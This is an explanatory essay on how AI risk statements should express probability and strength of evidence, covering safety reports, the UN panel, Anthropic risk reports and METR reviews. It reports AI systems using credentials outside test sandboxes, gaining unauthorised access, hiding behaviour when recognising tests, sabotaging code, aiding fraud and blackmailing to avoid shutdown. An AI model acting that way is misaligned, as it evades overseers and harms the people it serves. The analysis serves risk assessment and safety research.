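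A statement without a number can still describe the evidence. The MIT result could be reported as: "Specialists rated dangerous capabilities among the most severe of 24 AI risks. They disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and there is no record of such catastrophes to check their views against." *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) goes further and sets out the evidence for and against the risk and the quality of that evidence, which is much more useful than saying only that the risk "cannot be ruled out".

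The paper also uses "plausibility" as a qualitative alternative to likelihood, and quotes a definition that combines likelihood with judgements about the supporting knowledge. A risk could therefore become less plausible because it is less likely or because people know less about it, and a reader who sees only the word can't tell which. Setting out the evidence for and against avoids this problem, though a reader still can't tell whether the writer means 0.1% or 40%.

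### A lower and an upper value

The die example in the first section comes from Lohn's (2026) *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief. Lohn thinks probability suits randomness, such as which side of a die lands up, better than ignorance, such as what is on the sides. Because ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe, Lohn would have experts divide their certainty into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

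For the die, with one star, two blanks and three unseen sides, the three parts are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates a probability of 1/3 by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. This assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Somebody who thinks each unseen side is equally likely to be a star or a blank would expect 2.5 stars and put the probability at 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't depend on that choice, which is the best argument for reporting them.

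The three parts can also show the source of a disagreement. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction.

| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
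| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were the groups' real views, they would be arguing about the evidence against extinction and about how much nobody knows. The study suggests that they also disagreed about the evidence for it. The concerned group gave weight to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody asked them for the three parts, so we don't know the real split.

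The MIT survey has the same gap. Suppose the experts had put the evidence for a catastrophe at 2%, the evidence against it at 7.3%, and ignorance at the remaining 90.7%. Lohn's formula would then give the reported average of 21.5%, and the statement would be "Belief in a catastrophe is 2% and its plausibility is 93%." If the experts had claimed no ignorance, belief and plausibility would both be 21.5%. An interviewer can find out which case is closer to the experts' view by asking them how strong the evidence is on each side.

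Lohn's method has some support from outside the debate about extinction. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses the same mathematics, Dempster–Shafer theory, for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One advantage it lists is that the theory separates uncertainty from disbelief. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has often criticised the theory, still thinks it offers a rich language for describing evidence.

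Combining experts' estimates is harder. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, and another gives 4% for both. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. When experts conflict, the two values may not be limits on the probability. Analysts also have more practice at estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility, and nobody yet knows which kind of estimate is more accurate.

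Readers could also mistake a high Plausibility for a high probability. If nobody has gathered any evidence about a risk, its Plausibility is 100%, so a risk can look alarming only because the evidence is thin. Lohn expects that large Plausibility values may lead to more aggressive policy. That would be good if the risk is real, but a high Plausibility alone is no reason to think it is.

If 2% and 93% are limits on the probability of a catastrophe, an official may be able to decide whether to buy a safeguard without a narrower range, depending on what the safeguard costs. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion catastrophe is worth buying, on average, at any probability above 1%, and the whole range is above that. If the safeguard costs $30 billion, the probability has to be above 30%, so the official can't decide from the range alone.

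The official could then plan for the upper value, but that would justify spending heavily on every risk that nobody has studied. Planning for the lower value would mean ignoring new risks until they cause harm. Choosing a point in between amounts to choosing a probability, such as 11% for a point a tenth of the way up the range. It is usually better to look for a cheaper safeguard that is worth buying across most of the range, or to pay for research that would narrow it. If neither is possible, somebody has to choose a probability and defend it.

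### Ranges graded by confidence

The fourth format gives several ranges for the same event. Philosophers proposed it in 2018 to clarify how confidence relates to likelihood in IPCC reports. In their version, confidence applies to the probability range instead of the event, so authors can be more confident in a wider range without doing more research.

The IPCC's 2013 statement on climate sensitivity gave warming above 6°C a probability of 0–10% with medium confidence. Its main range for warming, given with high confidence, also implies that this probability is at most 34%. Under the proposal, these two claims are consistent because the evidence that the probability is below 34% is stronger than the evidence that it is below 10%. Each probability range must contain all the ranges with lower confidence.

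The MIT result could be reported like this, with invented figures: "The probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 is 15–30% (low confidence), 5–50% (medium confidence) or 0.1–75% (high confidence)." It would be wrong to give high confidence to the survey's 16.9–26.4% interval, because it describes the uncertainty in the average estimate of a particular kind of expert, and those experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

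The stakes then determine which range to use. A foundation choosing between two small research grants could use 15–30%, because a mistake would do little harm. A government deciding whether to halt the training of the most capable models should use the widest range and check whether the halt is still worthwhile at 0.1%. This matches how careful people act, and it lets analysts report a probability even when their confidence is low, which the IPCC's current rules discourage.

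The method is less helpful when both options are risky. Halting AI development and allowing a catastrophe could both cause great losses, and the widest range may include some probabilities that favour halting and others that favour continuing. The official then needs a further rule for choosing within the range, as with Lohn's two values. Someone also has to decide what counts as medium confidence and how high the stakes must be to require high confidence. Six numbers are also easy to misquote, and a headline writer could turn "0.1–75% (high confidence)" into "experts highly confident of 75% risk".

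### Matching the format to the reader

The format should depend on how readers will use the statement. A single probability suits people who compare many risks or follow one over time, and it is the only one of the four formats that is easy to score. Belief and Plausibility are most useful for deciding what to research, because they show how much of the estimate reflects ignorance. Graded ranges suit a single large decision when there is enough time to explain them. Leaving out the number makes sense mainly when the writer can't define the event precisely enough for anyone to tell later whether it happened.

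For most readers of a risk report, a good default is to combine one probability, the spread of credible estimates and a sentence on the evidence. The MIT result would then read: "Specialists gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody adds safeguards. Their answers varied widely. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The estimate rests on judgement because no such catastrophe has happened. Specialists who volunteer for these surveys may also be more worried than others."

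## Checking published statements about AI risk

The rewritten MIT result defines the harm, gives a probability and describes the evidence. Few published statements about AI risk do all three. Readers usually have to look for these parts, and one is often missing.

### A reading procedure

A reader can check a statement in four steps:

1. Identify the event and the period. What exactly would have to happen, which AI models does the statement cover, and by when?
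2. Look for a probability. If it is a word, look for the scale that defines it. "Could", "plausible" and "cannot rule out" don't give a probability.
3. Look for a rating or description of the evidence, and check that the evidence is about the same event.
4. List what nobody tested, including anything new since the writers stopped collecting evidence.

If the reader finds nothing at a step, they should write "not stated" rather than fill the gap from another step. For example, if a statement has weak evidence and gives no probability, the reader should not infer one from the weakness of the evidence.

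In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The event described is a novice getting meaningful help, which is far short of an attack, and they give no probability for either. The evidence is a set of inconclusive tests, and testing a model can't show whether a novice could get the materials. They add that it is hard to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back. Their statement doesn't support a headline that AI-assisted attacks are likely, or a reply that the companies found nothing to worry about.

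### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 report is the second edition, and its role for AI is similar to that of the IPCC's reports for climate. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report's summary divides emerging risks into those "already materialising, with documented harms" and those that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise".

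"Documented" describes the evidence and "severe" describes the size of the harm, but "more uncertain" could refer to the evidence or the probability. A reader who takes it to mean "less likely" mistakenly treats weak evidence of a harm as evidence against it. The division is mainly about evidence. According to the introduction, some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while for others, particularly those that depend on future AI capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

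Bengio and colleagues often distinguish strength of evidence from probability in individual findings. They say that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They describe the use of AI to manipulate people as documented but not yet widespread, which gives both the state of the evidence and a rough frequency.

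The summary and introduction use "likely" and "plausible" without tying either word to a range of probabilities, and they don't give a confidence rating for each finding. For example, the report calls it plausible that AI progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes cover almost everything that could happen, so calling them plausible rules out almost nothing. The report does include forecasts and scenarios, but they are about what AI will be able to do, and a reader can't turn them into probabilities of harm without further assumptions.

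There is a reasonable case for leaving out likelihoods, and the IPCC's rules wouldn't allow them for the least studied risks either. But the IPCC also rates evidence and agreement, which doesn't require probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues could have done the same. They already report that economists disagree about whether AI will cause large job losses. Labeling this "low agreement" would let readers compare it with the other risks. They also write that governments wanted the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks, which is hard to do without some indication of likelihood.

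The finding on loss of control shows why the period matters. Bengio and colleagues write in the summary, without qualification, that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so "current" means late 2025, which is a year and several generations of models ago for a reader in December 2026. They also write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. That weakens the evidence that current systems lack those capabilities. A fuller version would be: "As of late 2025, we judge that AI systems lack these capabilities, but our tests are becoming less able to detect them."

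### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the 40-member panel with Maria Ressa. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

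The reading procedure yields little from that sentence, which describes a trend without naming a harm or a date. The panel's summary doesn't give a probability or rate the evidence, but it warns policymakers that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. That warning is a good reason not to find thin evidence reassuring, but it applies equally whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

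The panel's wording was more careful in September 2026, when it published a brief about a security incident involving AI agents. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control" and that the panel doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The panel also separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents.

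The sentence still gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of severe loss of control at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both sign it. The panel's members probably couldn't agree on one figure, but they could publish the range of their estimates or state how much the incident had changed those estimates.

Other parts of the release are less carefully worded. According to the headline, key risk factors "came together", and a later passage describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". A journalist in a hurry is more likely to quote these phrases than the sentence about what the brief doesn't predict.

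The two bodies also define loss of control differently. In the International AI Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In the panel's brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A system that people manage to stop nine times out of ten would meet the panel's definition but might not meet the report's. The panel's event is therefore more probable, and a reader who compares quotes from the two documents could see a rise in danger that is partly due to the change of definition.

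### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Misalignment is when an AI model acts on aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has several times rated the risk that this leads to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August 2026 it changed the rating to "low".

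Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, published in September, attributes the higher rating to increased uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to a news story republished by Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating.

This may not be a mistake, because doubt about the argument behind a very low estimate usually raises the estimate. Suppose "very low" meant 1 in 1,000, and the incidents created a 5% chance that Anthropic's argument was wrong. If the risk would be 2% in that case, the total risk would be about 1 in 500. But if Anthropic still thought that "very low" was probably right, it may have left its estimate alone and added a safety margin. Readers can't tell which happened. "Very low, but we are less confident than we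 were in February" would have described the second case clearly.

The change was also easy to misreport. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website that monitors AI incidents, and an AI system wrote the site's summary of the August report. The summary's headline, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), gives the impression that Anthropic made its models more dangerous.

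The August report does well on the last step of the procedure. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the limitations section warns that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. Any of these would raise the probability. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this adds little evidence on the question because a misaligned model would have a motive to approve.

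### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed several of these ratings, and its judgements of the risk and of the evidence often point in different directions.

| Anthropic's rating | METR on the risk | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Claude Opus 4.6: "very low but not negligible" | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Misalignment, models as of July 2026: "low" | Agreed, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently |
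| Automated AI research, models as of July 2026: low | Agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold | Much of it had several plausible interpretations |

The middle row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. Its two judgements are compatible, just as an intelligence analyst can be almost certain of something while having low confidence in the evidence. Such a position needs a general reason. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

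That reason could soon stop applying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 0.5% chance that a misaligned model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.05%. If a later model has a 20% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the probability rises to 2%, forty times as high. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why readers shouldn't apply METR's agreement about the July models to the models Anthropic released in the autumn.

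METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement should be less reassuring. For example, a reader might think there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If METR would endorse the rating 90% of the time when the rating is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, its endorsement should lower that chance only to about 14%.

A company that quotes the agreement in METR's October review but leaves out "far from adequate" could lead readers to think an outside body has confirmed the evidence, while a critic who quotes only that phrase could lead them to think METR considers the risk high. Jurkovic and colleagues also call the review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and METR's changes in response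 to its comments were limited to wording, clarifications and some points of method.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) contains the judgements that the risk of a catastrophe is low and that a threshold Anthropic set as an early warning has plausibly been crossed. These judgements are about different events and are compatible, because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger becomes high. Someone who hears only about the threshold may think that a catastrophe is close.

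METR had much more access for this second piece of work, but readers saw less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave outsiders with little means of checking METR's judgement of the risk. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

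Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become much more powerful. She proposes that companies and outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. A precise statement with weak evidence is more useful for this purpose than a vague one that nobody could disprove.

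The first row of the table shows how a lack of incidents can reassure people too much. METR (2026) based part of its confidence about Opus 4.6 on weeks of use without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a pre-release test in January. Because this happened before release, it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use. But nobody noticed for about seven months, so a few weeks without a known incident are weak evidence that nothing has happened.

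### Why 3.1% in a test isn't a 3.1% risk

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk of misalignment as low. Help Net Security, a news site, reported one of the test results behind the rating. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

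The 3.1% applies only when somebody has left a gap in the sandbox, as the testers did on purpose, but a reader could easily take it to mean "there is a 3% chance that Claude will break out". Gaps in ordinary use may be much rarer, or of kinds the testers didn't think of. Using a credential without permission also doesn't always cause harm. These differences mostly make the probability of harm in a single use lower than 3.1%, although a model that people use billions of times could still cause harm fairly often.

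The model's awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses a different set of tests, in which Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, the tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or size.

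To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the 43% also held in the sandbox test. If the model took outside files only because it recognised the test, perhaps treating it as a game, the rate without awareness would be 0%. If it never took files when it recognised the test, but would otherwise have taken them as often in those scenarios as in the others, the rate would be 5.4%. If it would otherwise have taken them in all of those scenarios, the rate would be 46%. The true rate is probably far below 46%, but we can't tell from the 3.1% alone where in this range it lies.

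Test rates are better for comparing models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance unless the test was tiny, though part of it could come from a newer model recognising the test more often. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is much harder to distinguish from chance. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

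The choice of what to count can change a rate even more than the choice of test. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests gave a rate of 1 incident in 47,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four incidents in a wider search of 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 120 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of those for closer review by Claude, and counting only the flagged transcripts gives 1 in 2.3 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no internet access, so they could not have contained an incident of this kind. The rate of 1 in 120 million therefore makes the models look safer than the evidence allows. All three rates come from tests, training and similar internal work, so none is the rate among Anthropic's customers.

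### Probabilistic risk assessment

A test rate becomes useful for estimating harm when an analyst combines it with the probabilities of the other events that must happen for the harm to occur. Nuclear engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways an accident could start, follow each one through the safeguards that could stop it, estimate the probability of failure at each step, and add up the results. An analyst could do the same for an AI agent that works on a hospital's computers, as in this invented example.

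| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year the agent meets a locked system that it could get around | 100 | Hospital's own logs |
| Chance that it does so | 3.1% | Developer's test, in different conditions |
| Chance that monitoring doesn't stop it | 10% | Trial by hospital staff |
| Chance that patient care is disrupted as a result | 1% | Expert judgement |

Multiplying these gives about 0.003 disruptions a year, or roughly one every 320 years. Across 1,000 similar hospitals, that is about three a year. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each number and where more work would help most. The developer's test matches real conditions least well. If the true figure in the second row were ten times as high, the hospital would face a 3% chance of disruption each year.

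Wisakanto and colleagues set out a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors start from features of the system, such as its capabilities and what it has access to, and work out how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate bands for likelihood and severity, record the evidence and assumptions behind them, and combine the results in a report card. Starting from the system's features helps assessors think of harms that have never happened. But people still have to supply probabilities for those harms, and the total leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody thinks of.

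The nuclear industry's experience is a useful guide to how far to trust estimates of total risk. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated very low probabilities of serious reactor accidents. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small leak of coolant and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Its list of routes to an accident had been more useful than its estimate of the total risk, and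 the same may well be true for AI.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It supports a top-level claim, such as "Releasing this model does not pose an unacceptable risk", with smaller claims, which are in turn supported by evidence. Developers often state the top-level claim as simply true, although they can rarely be certain of it, so readers need to know how confident to be in the argument as a whole.

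*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried to determine how confident to be in an argument that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. It used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument might fail, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. It found that putting a number on confidence is difficult, but that trying to do so improves the argument because it makes people examine each step closely.

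For the claims at the bottom of the argument, the paper proposes a Delphi exercise in which language models replace the experts. This makes the estimates easier to repeat and inspect. However, copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has eight main claims. Suppose an argument needs eight claims to be true, and a reviewer gives each a 95% chance. If the claims fail independently, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 95%, and if they never fail together, it falls to 60%. A conclusion can therefore be much less certain than each of the claims it depends on. Anthropic's own conclusion could be firmer than this example suggests, because some of its claims describe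 safeguards that matter only if other claims are false.

If the argument in a safety case has a 66% chance of being sound, and the risk of catastrophe is zero when it is sound and 1% when it fails, the total risk is about 0.34%, not 34%. A reader who treats confidence in the argument as the probability of safety will usually get a much higher risk figure than the evidence supports.

Separate arguments for the same claim can also strengthen each other. Anthropic gives four arguments for judging it "very unlikely" that severe, widespread misalignment has gone unnoticed. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that this is "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained the models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" meant 20%, "somewhat unlikely" meant 35%, and each argument started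 from a 50% prior, four independent arguments would together give a probability of about 2%. If all four could fail for the same reason, such as a model that hides its aims whenever it might be observed, the probability would stay close to 20%. Whether "very unlikely" is justified depends on how independent the arguments are, and readers would need Anthropic's reasons for thinking them independent to rely on the phrase.

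### Strong demonstrations, unlikely disasters

Journalists and researchers can also exaggerate a risk when they treat good evidence of one thing as a high probability of another. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The headline had a real basis, since in certain tests where the models operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. But Anthropic's rating was largely about harm that a model might cause by its own actions, without a criminal's instructions. Axios explained this in the article, but gave the rating as "low, but not negligible", although Anthropic had written "very low". A reader who saw only the headline would learn that Claude could be misused, which is a different event from the one Anthropic had rated.

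Laboratory demonstrations are particularly easy to exaggerate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users to commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. The simulations followed up earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. The researchers clearly label the cases as experimental scenarios, but people who retell them often leave that out. Case studies also don't show how often something happens. If researchers tried 500 scenarios and accurately described only the four most alarming, readers would not learn what happened in the other 496.

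It would be just as wrong to dismiss a demonstration because it is artificial. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would secretly sabotage code in ordinary use. If a model that would do so has a 90% chance of sabotaging code in the simulation, and a model that wouldn't has a 45% chance, then seeing sabotage in the simulation raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. That is still small, but for a company that uses the model to write most of its code, it could be a good reason to check the code more carefully.

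The words that people use for real incidents cause similar trouble. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that "rogue" is a clickbait term that hides the important issues by treating AI agents as if they were people. Moody agrees that there is a problem, and counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and acted without permission. "Rogue" implies a motive, which is much harder to establish than an action, so a reader should check whether the evidence is about what an agent did or why.

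A journalist could report the simulations accurately in two sentences: "In simulations, AI agents from leading companies secretly changed code. The experiments can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work."

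## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

Someone who has read a risk statement correctly still has to decide what to do about it. Organisations often simplify the decision by using an evidence rating as the threshold for action, with a rule such as "we act on a risk once our confidence in it is at least medium". A hospital that followed this rule would ignore a severe risk that nobody had studied, and might pay to prevent a well-documented one that was too rare to be worth the money.

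Whether a safeguard is worth adopting now depends on the probability of the harm, its size and the cost of preventing it. The strength of the evidence mainly affects whether to investigate further before deciding.

### A worked decision

All the figures in this example are invented. An AI company's model could cause a loss of $5 billion over the next year. A safeguard costs $10 million for the year and would certainly prevent the loss. It pays for itself, on average, if the probability of the loss is above

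$10 million / $5 billion = 0.2%

The company puts the probability at 1%. Without the safeguard it would lose $50 million on average, so buying the safeguard saves $40 million.

The 1% could rest on strong or weak evidence. It might come from 10 such losses in 1,000 years of combined use of similar models, with no sign that some models are riskier than others. Or the company might suspect that this model has a hidden flaw and think there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists. If the probability of the loss is 10% with the flaw and zero without it, the overall probability is also 1%. The company should buy the safeguard today in both cases.

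The cases differ once the company can run a test. Suppose a perfect test for the flaw costs $2 million, and the company can finish it before release. If the 1% is based on a suspicion, the test has a 90% chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. The average cost falls from $10 million to $3 million, which is $2 million for the test plus a 10% chance of paying $10 million for the safeguard. The company should be willing to pay up to $9 million for the test. If the 1% is based on the long record, there is no suspected flaw to look for, so the company would buy the safeguard anyway and waste the $2 million.

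An imperfect test is worth less, and sometimes nothing. If the test catches the flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of the loss to about 0.11%, and the company can skip the safeguard. If it catches the flaw only half the time, a clean result leaves the probability at 0.53%, still above the 0.2% threshold for buying the safeguard. The company would then buy the safeguard whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay for the test. The test is useful here only if it catches the flaw at least 82% of the time. If there is an even chance that the model recognises the test and hides the flaw, a 90% detection rate falls to 45%, well below the required 82%.

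Strong evidence can also be a reason not to act. If the long record had shown a probability of 0.1%, the company would spend $10 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million.

These averages suit a company that could survive the loss. If the loss would bankrupt it, or would fall mostly on people who had no say in the decision, it should buy the safeguard at probabilities below 0.2% too.

### When the harm can happen during the test

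Now suppose the model is already in use and the perfect test takes three months. A quarter of the year's risk falls in that period, so waiting for the result without a safeguard costs $12.5 million on average.

| What the company does | Average cost if the 1% rests on a long record | Average cost if it rests on a suspected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Buys the safeguard for the year | $10 million | $10 million |
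| Tests without the safeguard, then decides | $22 million | $15.25 million |
| Runs the safeguard during the test, then decides | $12 million | $5.25 million |

Even for the suspected flaw, testing without protection is now worse than buying the safeguard outright. It would be better only if the test took less than about seven weeks. The cheapest choice for that flaw is to run the safeguard for three months and drop it if the test is clean.

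That choice exists only if the company can drop the safeguard. Suppose instead that a law would require the safeguard for ten years, whatever the test shows. Passing the law now costs $100 million. Waiting three months for the test, and passing the law only if the flaw exists, costs about $24 million on average. The probability and the evidence are the same, but waiting is now much better.

### The evidence dilemma

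Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. It doesn't recommend particular policies.

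In the worked decision, the answer depended on how easily someone could undo the action and how soon the evidence would arrive. Evidence about AI sometimes arrives too late to help. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial as part of its work on biological risks, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. When waiting won't settle the question, it has the drawbacks of delay without the benefit, which favours measures that a government or company can easily reverse.

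### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill in a letter, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Having little evidence doesn't show that the probability of mass casualties is too low for the bill to be worthwhile.

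*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Another is that some harms are harder to measure. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler bias in how it describes them is harder to find.

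Unprecedented failures are also easy to neglect. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues write that the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because by the calculation behind the rule of three, they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

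Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they would accept. It doesn't show that today's requests are insincere, and bias can also exaggerate risk, as when researchers publish only their most alarming simulations.

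Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, for example by banning certain uses. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

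Process rules play the role of the test in the worked decision, since they impose a burden in order to gather information. They are worth having only if the information could change what somebody does, which it can't if officials don't read the reports. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and call the burden light, since leading developers had already promised to do some of them. That seems right for the largest companies, but all 15 would burden a small developer much more. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments. Since then, according to Anthropic, laws in California and New York and codes of practice in the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

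On the other side of the debate, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues say the milestones the group proposed, such as a list of risks and research on each, are too vague to work. They also object that the article didn't disclose the business ties of five of the 17.

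Members of the group have since disclosed such ties and made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to share more safety information, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith. They also suggest agreeing in advance on how policy should respond to particular evidence, so that people who expect different results can still settle on a plan. They acknowledge the tobacco industry's tactics. The two sides therefore agree on much of what to do now, and differ mainly on how suspicious to be of calls for more evidence and how much evidence to require for rules that are costly or hard to reverse.

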